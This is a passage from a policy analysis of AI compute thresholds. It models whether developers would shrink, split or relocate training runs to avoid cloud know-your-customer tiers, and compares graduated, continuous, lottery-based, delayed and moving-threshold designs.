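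The 1 million dollars is only an illustration, and any company's own estimate deserves the same caution as the banks' claims about the cost of Dodd-Frank. The maximum EU fine is more certain, at 15 million euros or more. That exceeds the estimated chip cost of a run at the threshold, so a small developer that hides a run risks a fine larger than its spending on chips.

### Where known models lie

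Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, searched company announcements, test rankings and popular downloads for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its list, whose text dates from mid-2025, has 33 models and gives a compute figure for 25 of them. Those 25 are grouped below into bands, each starting at twice the compute of the one before.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Number of models |
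|---|---|
| 1 to just under 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to just under 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 to just under 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 8 × 10²⁵ to just under 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁶ or more | 1 |

If many developers had cut their runs to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the first band should contain fewer models than the second. The two counts are almost equal, so there is no visible missing mass. One of the nine models in the first band, Inflection-2.5, is there because of an assumption by Epoch AI. Its developer said the model had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

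Five models in the list are within a factor of two of 10²⁶ FLOP. Four are below it, between 5.0 and 6.4 × 10²⁵, and one is above it, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The cluster below the line may not be bunching, because all the listed models came before California passed its law. Few developers could train anything larger in mid-2025, and models become rarer near the largest feasible training run whether or not there is a rule.

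The EU comparison lacks a count of models just below the threshold because Epoch AI set out to find models above it and did not tabulate those just below. It mentions a few in its method notes, such as Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also counts 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ but can't confidently place there. There would be more than twice as many models just below the threshold as just above if all 22 were between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, but no excess if most were much smaller.

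### Why a bunching test would be weak

The largest obstacle is measurement. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both estimates were above the threshold, although both models were trained with less compute than the threshold.

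Errors of this size would hide even deliberate bunching, because they would spread a sharp cluster across both sides of the threshold. Assume the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and average a factor of 2.2. If 100 developers each stopped training a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 46 of the models would appear to be above the 10²⁵ threshold. Only 27 would appear to be between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and the rest would appear smaller.

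The small number of models also makes bunching hard to detect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found that from 2017 to 2023 developers devoted roughly ten times as much compute in total to models ten times as large, which implies about the same number of models at each size. Without a threshold, each doubling of compute well below the largest runs should therefore contain about as many models as the next. If there were nine models between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, we would expect about nine between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Finding 14 there would be an excess of more than 50 per cent, but chance could easily produce a difference of five between two counts of this size. The count below 10²⁵ would have to reach about 18, twice the expected number, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

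Researchers could wait for more models, but training compute grows so fast that pooling several years of data would mix companies far below the threshold with companies that had passed it long ago.

Voluntary disclosure won't supply the missing compute data. Thomson Reuters could publish its figures at no risk because its models are far below 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would invite questions about its method if it published, so it may prefer not to. The published figures would then cover too few models near the threshold, where a bunching test needs them.

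Epoch AI's list also ends at about the time the EU duties began, so at most it could show developers preparing for them. It may be more useful as a baseline. A researcher could repeat the count for models released since August 2025 and see whether models just above 10²⁵ FLOP have become rarer relative to those just below. The Commission could do this much better, because it can ask companies for exact compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold.

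### How many models the thresholds will catch

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes into training models for release. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
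|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Some of these models will fall outside the laws. Some developers will release theirs only in China, for example, and the forecast includes video generators that may not count as general-purpose. The forecast leaves out modified versions of existing models, which could add to the total. The underlying database favours well-known models, so it misses more of the smaller ones.

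Kumar and Manning warn that the rules could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold. Their forecast does not include this effect, and its data on model sizes predate the EU duties, so it resembles the counterfactual distribution in a bunching study. However, it is too uncertain to serve as one. If developers kept a fifth of the 165 models expected above 10²⁵ FLOP below that threshold, 132 would remain above it, which is still well within the forecast range.

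Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. A record run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵, and a new record of 2 × 10²⁷ would raise it to 2 × 10²⁶. This threshold would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. A fixed threshold catches more new models each year.

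Developers would find it harder to aim just below such a threshold, and harder to plan for the duties, because its position would depend on training runs that competitors might not have announced. The EU's rules already contain some of this uncertainty. They presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but they define those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the number as technology improves.

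## Whether developers would shrink or split training runs

Too few models lie near the legal thresholds for anyone to count how many developers have stayed below them. A simple calculation can still show how strong the incentive to stay below would be. A hypothetical cloud tier starts at *T* FLOP and places a fixed burden *F* of paperwork, delay and disclosure on every customer above it. If *F* is small compared with the price of a large training run, only developers who wanted slightly more than *T* would gain by shrinking their runs. If the check could end in refusal, many more customers would have a reason to stay below the tier or go elsewhere.

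### The loss from a smaller run

Suppose each doubling of training compute adds the same amount to a model's value, so that value grows with the logarithm of compute. If compute costs *p* per FLOP, a run of *C* FLOP earns the developer

*v* × ln(*C*) − *p* × *C*

plus a constant, where *v* reflects how much the developer gains from a better model. One more FLOP adds *v*/*C* to the model's value, and this gain shrinks as the run grows. The developer keeps adding compute until the gain equals the price. A developer who would choose a run *r* times as large as *T* must therefore have *v* = *p* × *r* × *T*.

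Cutting that run to *T* saves *pT*(*r* − 1) in computing costs but gives up *prT* × ln(*r*) of value. The net loss is

*pT* × (*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1)

and the developer cuts the run if *F* is larger than this.

Suppose a run at *T* costs 10 million dollars, roughly the chip cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at the price Thomson Reuters reported. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that many companies had already spent more than 10 million dollars on a run, but that very few in the United States had spent 100 million.

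A developer that would otherwise train at 1.2 times *T* saves 2 million dollars by cutting to *T* but gives up about 2.19 million in value, a net loss of about 190,000 dollars. A developer that would otherwise train at twice *T* saves 10 million and gives up 13.9 million, a net loss of about 3.9 million. The loss is small close to the threshold because the last units of compute are worth only slightly more than they cost. For small cuts, the loss grows with the square of the cut, so a developer that cuts to *T* from 20 per cent above it loses about four times as much as one that cuts from 10 per cent above.

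The formula also gives the largest run a developer would shrink for a given *F*. The last column of the table assumes the same number of models in each doubling of compute, which is roughly what Kumar and Manning found for 2017 to 2023.

| Cost of being above the tier, *F* (dollars) | Largest run that shrinks to *T* | Share of runs between *T* and 2*T* that shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.014 × *T* | 2% |
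| 10,000 | 1.045 × *T* | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1.145 × *T* | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.48 × *T* | 57% |

A basic identity check probably belongs near the top of this table, since even the highest estimate for a cash report was 81 dollars. An outside audit or a few weeks' delay could belong near the bottom. Public estimates put about nine models just above the EU threshold in mid-2025. If there were nine models between *T* and 2*T*, a cost of 100,000 dollars would move about two of them below *T*.

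### Changing the assumptions

The formula depends on *F* as a share of the cost of a run at *T*, so the price of compute affects the result. Hardware improvements have multiplied the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate, a run at *T* that costs 10 million dollars today will cost about 3 million in three years. Developers facing a compliance cost of 100,000 dollars would then have reason to cut runs of up to about 1.27 times *T*, compared with 1.145 times now. If the threshold is fixed in FLOP, their reason to shrink runs therefore grows each year unless compliance costs also fall.

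Value may also grow faster than the logarithm of compute. One measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the time horizon rises with training compute to the power 0.454 if the algorithms stay the same. If a model's value is proportional to its time horizon, cutting a run from 1.2*T* to *T* loses about 100,000 dollars instead of 190,000, and cutting it from 2*T* to *T* loses 1.9 million instead of 3.9 million.

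A developer loses less when compute is more productive because both versions start from one who has already bought compute up to the point where the last unit only pays for itself. For a developer who wanted 1.2*T*, the unit bought at *T* was worth 1.2 times its price with logarithmic value but only 1.1 times its price with the power law, so the developer loses less by giving it up.

The assumption that developers can buy as much compute as they want matters much more. A developer may have to stop at 1.2*T* because it has run out of chips or money, even though the last dollar it spends brings in two dollars. Cutting to *T* would save it 2 million dollars but give up about 4.4 million in value, for a net loss of 2.4 million dollars, nearly 13 times as large as in the basic case. A developer whose model would only narrowly beat a competitor's for a large contract would also lose a lot by shrinking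 its run, and would accept almost any paperwork instead.

*F* can also vary between customers. A company that trains five models a year above the tier may have to pass the check only once. To avoid the check, it would have to shrink all five models, so its losses would add up while the saving stayed the same.

Delay could easily be the largest part of *F*. If a 10-million-dollar run takes 100 days, the chips cost 100,000 dollars a day. Waiting two days with the chips reserved would cost more than the 190,000-dollar loss from shrinking a run of 1.2*T*. If the provider completes the check before the reservation begins, the delay may cost almost nothing.

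### How much capability a smaller run gives up

The money values are assumptions, but researchers have measured how capability changes with compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For models built with the same method and data but different amounts of compute, capability was close to a straight line in the logarithm of training compute:

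capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope *k* averaged 0.168, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. Cutting a run from 1.2*T* to *T* therefore lowers capability by 0.168 × ln(1.2), or about 0.03 points. The best models available have gained about 0.55 points a year, so the cut equals about 20 days of progress. Halving a run lowers capability by 0.12 points, or about 11 weeks of progress.

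The time horizon estimate leads to a similar conclusion. With an exponent of 0.454, cutting a run from 1.2*T* to *T* shortens the time horizon by about 8 per cent, and halving a run shortens it by about 27 per cent. A model that would have completed half of two-hour tasks would instead complete half of tasks lasting about 110 minutes after the smaller cut, or about 88 minutes after the larger one.

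Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, a model that would have scored 70 per cent would score about 68.7 per cent if the developer cut the run from 1.2*T* to *T*, and about 64.8 per cent if the developer halved it.

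All three estimates have weaknesses. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their results ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Whitfill and colleagues used two families and saw some levelling off among the largest models, where a cut would therefore have less effect than the formula suggests. But even if the slopes were twice as steep, most users would find a cut of this size hard to notice.

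The difference between 1.2*T* and *T* is also small compared with other differences between models. Among the main developers, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test performance 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, after accounting for the developer and the release period. Some of that gap exists because some models were built for purposes other than this test. Still, a developer's choices about data and training can easily matter more than a 20% difference in compute.

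By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a developer who trains a smaller model also reduces the risk. The calculation suggests that this reduction is modest, because a model just below the tier would be nearly as capable as the one the developer wanted. Yet the provider would not have checked it as closely.

### Regaining the loss through better algorithms

A developer who trains below the tier can wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. If algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, they offset a cut from *rT* to *T* in ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years. For *r* = 1.2, this takes about two months if *g* = 3 and about five weeks if *g* = 6. For *r* = 2, it takes about seven and a half months if *g* = 3 and just over four and a half months if *g* = 6.

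Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 times a year from time horizons, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year.

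Other recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the work on the capability scale, gives a best guess of 10 times a year once the later stages of training are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute and gets 16 to 60 times a year.

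| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Months to regain a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) | 2.2 (1.2 to 3.8) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (95% interval 1.9 to 37) | 1.7 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1 to 50) | 1.2 (0.6 to never) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.2) |
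| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The highest figures deserve the least confidence. Epoch AI warns that lines like MIRI's often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally given absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. MIRI also measures how fast later developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. This measure suits a customer who wants to match last year's best model, but not one trying to produce this year's.

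A developer who stays at *T* might also not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Earlier work had put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times, but the inventions they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as runs get larger. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

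If much of developers' efficiency gain comes from larger runs, a developer whose runs stop growing will gain more slowly. But the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a developer at 10²⁵ has already passed the scale at which most of the known gains appear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that work better in small runs. A tier would have to affect many developers for a long time to redirect research this way.

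Better algorithms also don't help a developer catch up with a competitor that passes the check and trains at 1.2*T*, because the competitor can use the same new methods two months later and will still be ahead. Waiting helps a company that needs a model good enough for a particular job, such as sorting insurance claims, but not a company whose customers want the best model available.

### Whether developers want to use less compute anyway

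In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds differ from thresholds based on company size. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act works against that goal. Developers already try to reduce compute because it is a cost, so a compute threshold adds to an existing incentive. As an example of how quickly developers economise, Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

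Developers are more like banks than they seem, even though compute is a cost. A bank doesn't want assets for their own sake either, and it stops growing when another loan would no longer be profitable. A small cut in assets therefore costs it little profit. Similarly, a developer who cuts a run from 1.1*T* to *T* loses an amount equal to only about 0.4 per cent of the larger run's cost.

Better efficiency also does not necessarily lead developers to use less compute. If value grows with the logarithm of compute, an algorithm that doubles efficiency makes every run more valuable by the same amount, so the developer's preferred run stays the same size. The largest developers have used more compute as efficiency improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Efficiency was also improving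 severalfold a year over that period.

Ball's argument works best for customers who need a fixed level of capability, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient halves the compute they need. Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest amount of compute a major developer used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied. A customer with a fixed need who is slightly above *T* will soon be below it without trying to avoid the rule, and a regulator might mistake this ordinary progress for bunching.

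Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the thresholds. It argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that leading companies are betting on still larger runs. The article and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both argue, like Heim and Koessler, that the cost of compute keeps small developers below a threshold.

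The formula supports the defenders when a developer wants to train far above the tier. If *T* is 10 million dollars, a developer who wants to spend three times *T* loses about 13 million by stopping at *T*, far more than a customer check is likely to cost. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute, so a leading developer has few ways to make up for a much smaller run.

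That evidence ends in March 2025, though, and newer models complicate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this. The example shows that a leading developer can sometimes release a better model after a smaller run, although one model doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

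Neither argument settles what medium-sized developers would do if they wanted a training run between 1 and 1.5 times *T*. They don't need to lead the field, and they would lose little from a small cut. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that thresholds could encourage developers to game the number instead of reducing risk. Cohere builds models for businesses and would have to follow such rules, so its warning shows that developers have thought about the incentive, but not that any have acted on it.

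Ball has since moved away from counting compute for each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of a particular model. A developer could not escape these rules by shrinking one training run, but it could still adjust to whatever test decides which companies are large, as banks and French employers did.

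### Splitting compared with complying

If splitting a run works, the developer loses no capability, so it would compare the other costs of splitting directly with *F*. Splitting a training run is much harder than splitting a cash deposit, because it takes engineers' time and makes errors and delays more likely.

These costs grow with the size of the run, while the cost of a check is mostly fixed. In the example, a run at twice *T* costs 20 million dollars. If splitting raised that by 2 per cent, it would add 400,000 dollars, four times the cost of a 100,000-dollar check. For a run of 200 million dollars, splitting would be cheaper than the same check only if it added less than 0.05 per cent. Developers with the largest runs therefore have the least reason to split them to avoid paperwork.

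Delay can be a bigger burden for a leading developer than engineering. The best models gain about 0.046 points a month on Ho and colleagues' scale. Releasing a model a month late would put a developer as far behind as training it on time with about a quarter less compute. A month-long check would have the same effect, so a slow check would remove much of the advantage of complying.

The legal risk would depend on the rule. Splitting a run might be lawful if a tier applied separately to each account, and would be an offence if legislators banned it, as Congress in 1986 banned splitting cash deposits to evade reporting. Most ways of splitting a run would at least require the customer to give a provider false or incomplete answers, and it could lose its account in the middle of a run as a result. If the penalty were 10 million dollars, a 1 per cent chance of paying it would cancel out a saving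 of 100,000 dollars. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that cloud providers could probably detect splitting.

Transformer calls it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, when there is a good chance someone would eventually find out. This is convincing for an established company with investors, employees who might talk and a business to lose, but less so for a customer that expects the provider to turn it away, for example because export rules bar it from using the chips.

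For such a customer, complying means not training the model at all, rather than spending 100,000 dollars, so even a difficult and risky alternative could look worthwhile. Drug dealers have a similar reason to split cash deposits, whereas a restaurant owner who splits them only avoids a form. Some customers of both kinds would probably split training runs to stay below a cloud tier, but far fewer innocent ones would, because they would find splitting a run much more troublesome than filling in the form.

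### Compute that a rule doesn't count

A developer can also stay below a tier by using more of the kinds of compute that the rule doesn't count. A rule that counts only one kind makes the others relatively more attractive, much as a tax on wine leads some people to drink beer. The developer doesn't have to hide anything, and may have changed its mix of compute for other reasons.

Developers now have more ways to use compute outside pre-training than when regulators drew up the first compute thresholds. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind explained in 2025 that pre-training had accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Since then, developers have made more use of distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Rules often leave out some of the compute used for these methods, although the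 EU's guidelines count more of it than the revoked American order did.

These methods can produce large gains for the compute they use. Epoch AI and its co-authors compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. They guess that this further training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as the original pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 use more compute on each answer, which a threshold for training compute would not cover.

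Suppose uncounted compute is 90 per cent as useful per dollar as compute that counts towards the tier. Under the formula, a developer who wanted twice *T* would then lose about 1 million dollars by staying at *T* and buying the best amount of uncounted compute, compared with 3.9 million if it could buy none. With *F* at 1 million dollars, the largest run a developer would shrink rises from about 1.5 to 2 times *T*. The alternative makes little difference close to the threshold, where a developer who wanted 1.2*T* would lose about 150,000 dollars instead of 190,000.

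Nvidia's redesigned chips performed worse in ways that buyers could measure, but a model that substitutes uncounted compute for counted compute may be just as capable as the one the developer first planned. The developer would then escape the check without reducing the risk to the public.

### Other providers and owned chips

Customers can also move to a provider that doesn't apply the tier. If that provider charges 2 per cent more, a run of 12 million dollars costs an extra 240,000 dollars, so paying 100,000 for the check is still cheaper. A customer would switch only if the premium were below about 0.8 per cent, or below 0.1 per cent for a run of 100 million dollars. Moving data and software adds to the cost of switching, so a customer who hasn't yet chosen a provider is more likely to go to one that doesn't apply the tier.

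Besides costing money, a check requires the customer to reveal information to its cloud provider. Some of the largest cloud companies train their own models, so a developer may be reluctant to tell them how big its next model will be or what it is for. Such a developer might pay well over 0.8 per cent more to rent from a company that doesn't compete with it.

A company that owns its chips avoids the provider's check, but it has to pay for them upfront, secure space and electricity, and keep the chips busy after the run ends. A company that needs $10 million of computing once would be unlikely to build a data centre to avoid a check that costs $100,000. But if it trains and runs models all year, it might already be considering building one, and avoiding the check could be enough reason to go ahead.

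The largest developers are the most likely to have this choice. Google owns its data centres, and others have close partnerships with a cloud company. If a tier applied only to ordinary rented computing, some of the biggest training runs would fall outside it for reasons unrelated to the rule. A larger share of the customers still covered would be medium-sized developers that lose little by making a training run slightly smaller.

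## Graduated obligations for cloud compute tiers

The number of medium-sized developers that stay just below a cloud tier depends largely on how much the cost of compliance jumps at the threshold. A regulator could make the jump smaller by dividing the duties into steps, letting them rise continuously or delaying them. It could also raise the threshold as training runs grow, or check some customers below it. All five designs add complexity or leave some runs less closely checked, and a cheap, fast check above a single threshold may work better than any of them.

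### What a single jump would do

Suppose a run at *T* costs 10 million dollars, and crossing *T* costs the developer 600,000 dollars in paperwork and waiting, or 6 per cent of the run. The price is roughly right for the EU's threshold, since Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 7 million. A developer that wanted *r* times *T* shrinks its run to *T* if

*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1

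is less than 0.06. This is true up to *r* = 1.37, and a developer at that point cuts its run by 27 per cent.

Suppose also that developers' planned runs are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, with nine in each doubling of compute and so 27 between *T* and 8*T*. The jump then leads developers to shrink 45 per cent of the nine runs planned between *T* and 2*T*, or about four, to below *T*. Those developers give up some capability and also avoid the check.

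As before, the calculation assumes that value grows with the logarithm of compute and that every developer can buy as much compute as it wants. It also assumes that every developer who would gain by shrinking a run does so. Many Pakistani taxpayers passed up a much more obvious gain, so the real numbers would probably be lower under every design.

### Several small steps

A regulator could divide the 600,000 dollars of duties into three parts of 200,000, which begin at *T*, 2*T* and 4*T*.

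| Step | Cost as a share of a run at the step | Largest planned run that shrinks to the step | Largest cut | Share of runs in the next doubling that shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 2% | 1.21 × *T* | 17% | 27% |
| 2*T* | 1% | 2.29 × *T* | 13% | 19% |
| 4*T* | 0.5% | 4.41 × *T* | 9% | 14% |

Replacing the single jump with three steps lowers the largest cut in a run's size to stay below a threshold from 27 to 17 per cent, but about a third more runs are cut. The number of runs cut grows roughly with the square root of the cost of crossing a threshold, so a step that costs a third as much as the single jump still affects more than half as many runs.

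The steps also weaken oversight between *T* and 2*T*, where a developer now has only a third of the duties. If the regulator wanted the full set to apply from *T*, it would have to put the other steps lower, at *T*/4 and *T*/2. That would be worse than the single jump, because developers would shrink about 2.6 times as many runs. A run at *T*/4 costs only 2.5 million dollars, so the 200,000-dollar step would add 8 per cent, and developers would cut runs there by up to 30 per cent.

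The American bank reform of 2018 and 2019 is the closest real test of whether several steps cause less bunching than one, but too few banks have assets near the new thresholds to tell.

### Duties that rise continuously

With a 10 per cent charge on compute above *T*, a developer's total cost does not jump at *T*. A developer that planned to use *r* × *T*, above the threshold, adds compute until another FLOP is worth 1.1 times its price before the charge, which happens at *r* × *T* / 1.1. Developers that planned between *T* and 1.1*T* therefore stop at *T*, and those that planned more shrink their runs by about 9 per cent.

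Only about one of the 27 planned runs ends up exactly at *T*, so there would be little bunching. But the charge affects all 27 runs, and it costs more than the 600,000-dollar jump for any run larger than 1.6*T*. Once planned runs extend beyond about 1.75*T*, the charge also reduces total capability more than the jump does. A regulator that looked only for bunching could miss that this design was the most damaging.

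A lower rate would do less harm, but real duties come in whole units. Suppose a review costs 20,000 dollars and falls due when a customer crosses *T* and again after every further 2 million dollars of compute. The average charge is only 1 per cent, but each review adds a small jump in cost, and the first would lead customers to shrink runs planned at between *T* and 1.06*T* to stay below the threshold.

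A lottery avoids this problem. The regulator could keep the full 600,000-dollar review but select customers at random, with a probability that rises linearly from zero at *T* to one at 4*T*. Each extra dollar of compute then adds two cents to the expected cost of review. Customers would cut a run to *T* only if they had planned it at up to 1.02*T*, and would shrink larger runs by about 2 per cent, up to the size at which review is certain. But the regulator would review only about four in ten runs between *T* and 4*T*, and two customers with identical runs could face very different burdens. Customers who dislike uncertainty would also react more strongly than estimated here.

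Tax evidence suggests that gradual increases cause less bunching than jumps. When Pakistan softened its tax jumps for wage earners, the bunching almost disappeared within a year. But Pakistani companies bunched heavily at a kink they could reach by inventing costs, so a smooth design works best if the provider meters the compute instead of relying on the customer's report.

### Which checks can be divided

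Some duties, such as identifying a company's owners, can't rise gradually. A provider gains little from verifying only a third of them.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists checks that a cloud provider might make. To verify a customer's identity, the provider would compare government registers with proof that the company exists, the names of its directors, and the birth dates, nationalities and addresses of its ultimate owners. A provider does this work once, whatever the size of the run. Other checks can grow with use, such as monitoring whether a customer's computing still fits its stated purpose, investigating anyone the customer sublets chips to, and keeping records.

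If the regulator phases in only the second kind of duty, the full cost of the identity check still arrives at once, just as Finland's VAT relief left the paperwork in place. Suppose verifying a company and its owners costs $100,000 of the $600,000, and the regulator spreads the other $500,000 evenly between *T* and 4*T*. If the identity check stays at *T*, companies will still shrink runs planned at up to 1.16*T* to stay below the threshold. If the provider has already made the check at a much lower volume, they will shrink only runs planned at up to 1.02*T*.

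But the early check has to be cheap. A run at a hundredth of *T* costs 100,000 dollars, so a 100,000-dollar investigation would double the cost. A basic check for 1,000 dollars would add 1 per cent and make developers cut runs by at most 13 per cent, and these runs would be far smaller than any the tier is meant to catch. The provider could keep the expensive inquiries for customers whose basic details raise doubts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that banks use such "enhanced due diligence" for high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

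Checking identity early also makes splitting easier to detect. Suppose one person owns four accounts that each use 0.4*T*. A provider that knows they share an owner can add up their usage and get 1.6*T*, but one that asks about ownership only above *T* would never ask about any of the four.

The risk of refusal can't be phased in either, because a customer that expects the provider to turn it away stands to lose the whole run, even if the paperwork is lighter.

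### A delay before duties apply

France's five-year delay reduces the cost of crossing the 50-employee threshold because the duties are permanent and a firm expects to exist for many years. A training run, however, lasts weeks or months. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 4,000 H100 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 73 days, and 10,000 reach it in 29. A customer with 4,000 chips could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP during a 90-day grace period and close its account before the duties took effect.

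A long delay removes the jump for a one-off customer only because the check never happens. For a customer that trains continuously, the delay has a smaller effect, but it still postpones the check during the period when the provider knows least about the customer. Silicon Valley Bank grew so fast that some requirements had not yet taken effect when it failed, and an AI developer can grow much faster than a bank. If the delay restarted with each account, a customer could also renew it by opening another account.

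The November rule on remote access gives some existing arrangements a 90-day transition but gives new customers none. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify, and also describes a 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit. Limiting a transition to existing services avoids interrupting them suddenly, without creating an exemption that new customers can use repeatedly.

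Allowing a short delay could still help if it applied only to the paperwork. Suppose the 600,000-dollar cost consists of 100,000 dollars of staff time and five days of paying 100,000 dollars a day for reserved chips while waiting to start. If the provider verifies the customer's identity first and lets training begin while it completes the rest, the jump in cost at the threshold falls to 100,000 dollars. The largest planned run that a customer would shrink to stay below the threshold then falls from 1.37*T* to about 1.14*T*.

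In a 100-day run at *T*, the customer would use about 5 per cent of the compute before the review ended. The provider can stop a run at any time, as Egan and Heim point out, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could also slow a customer's access until it has the necessary approval, much as a bank flags a payment. But the customer would lose the money it had spent if the provider then refused, so starting a run before the review ends works best for customers who are likely to pass.

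### Thresholds that move with the largest runs

A threshold tied to the largest training runs keeps the jump small compared with the price of a run. Under a fixed threshold, the jump becomes a larger share of that price as computing gets cheaper. Customers may still bunch below each new level of a tied threshold, as British companies did below the VAT threshold, because the jump remains.

Suppose compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year and the largest runs grow fourfold. The table compares a fixed threshold with one that grows at the same rate as the runs. Crossing either threshold costs 600,000 dollars.

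| Years after launch | Fixed: cost of a run at the threshold | Fixed: largest cut | Moving: cost of a run at the threshold | Moving: largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 million dollars | 27% | 10.0 million dollars | 27% |
| 1 | 6.7 million | 31% | 26.7 million | 18% |
| 2 | 4.4 million | 36% | 71.1 million | 12% |

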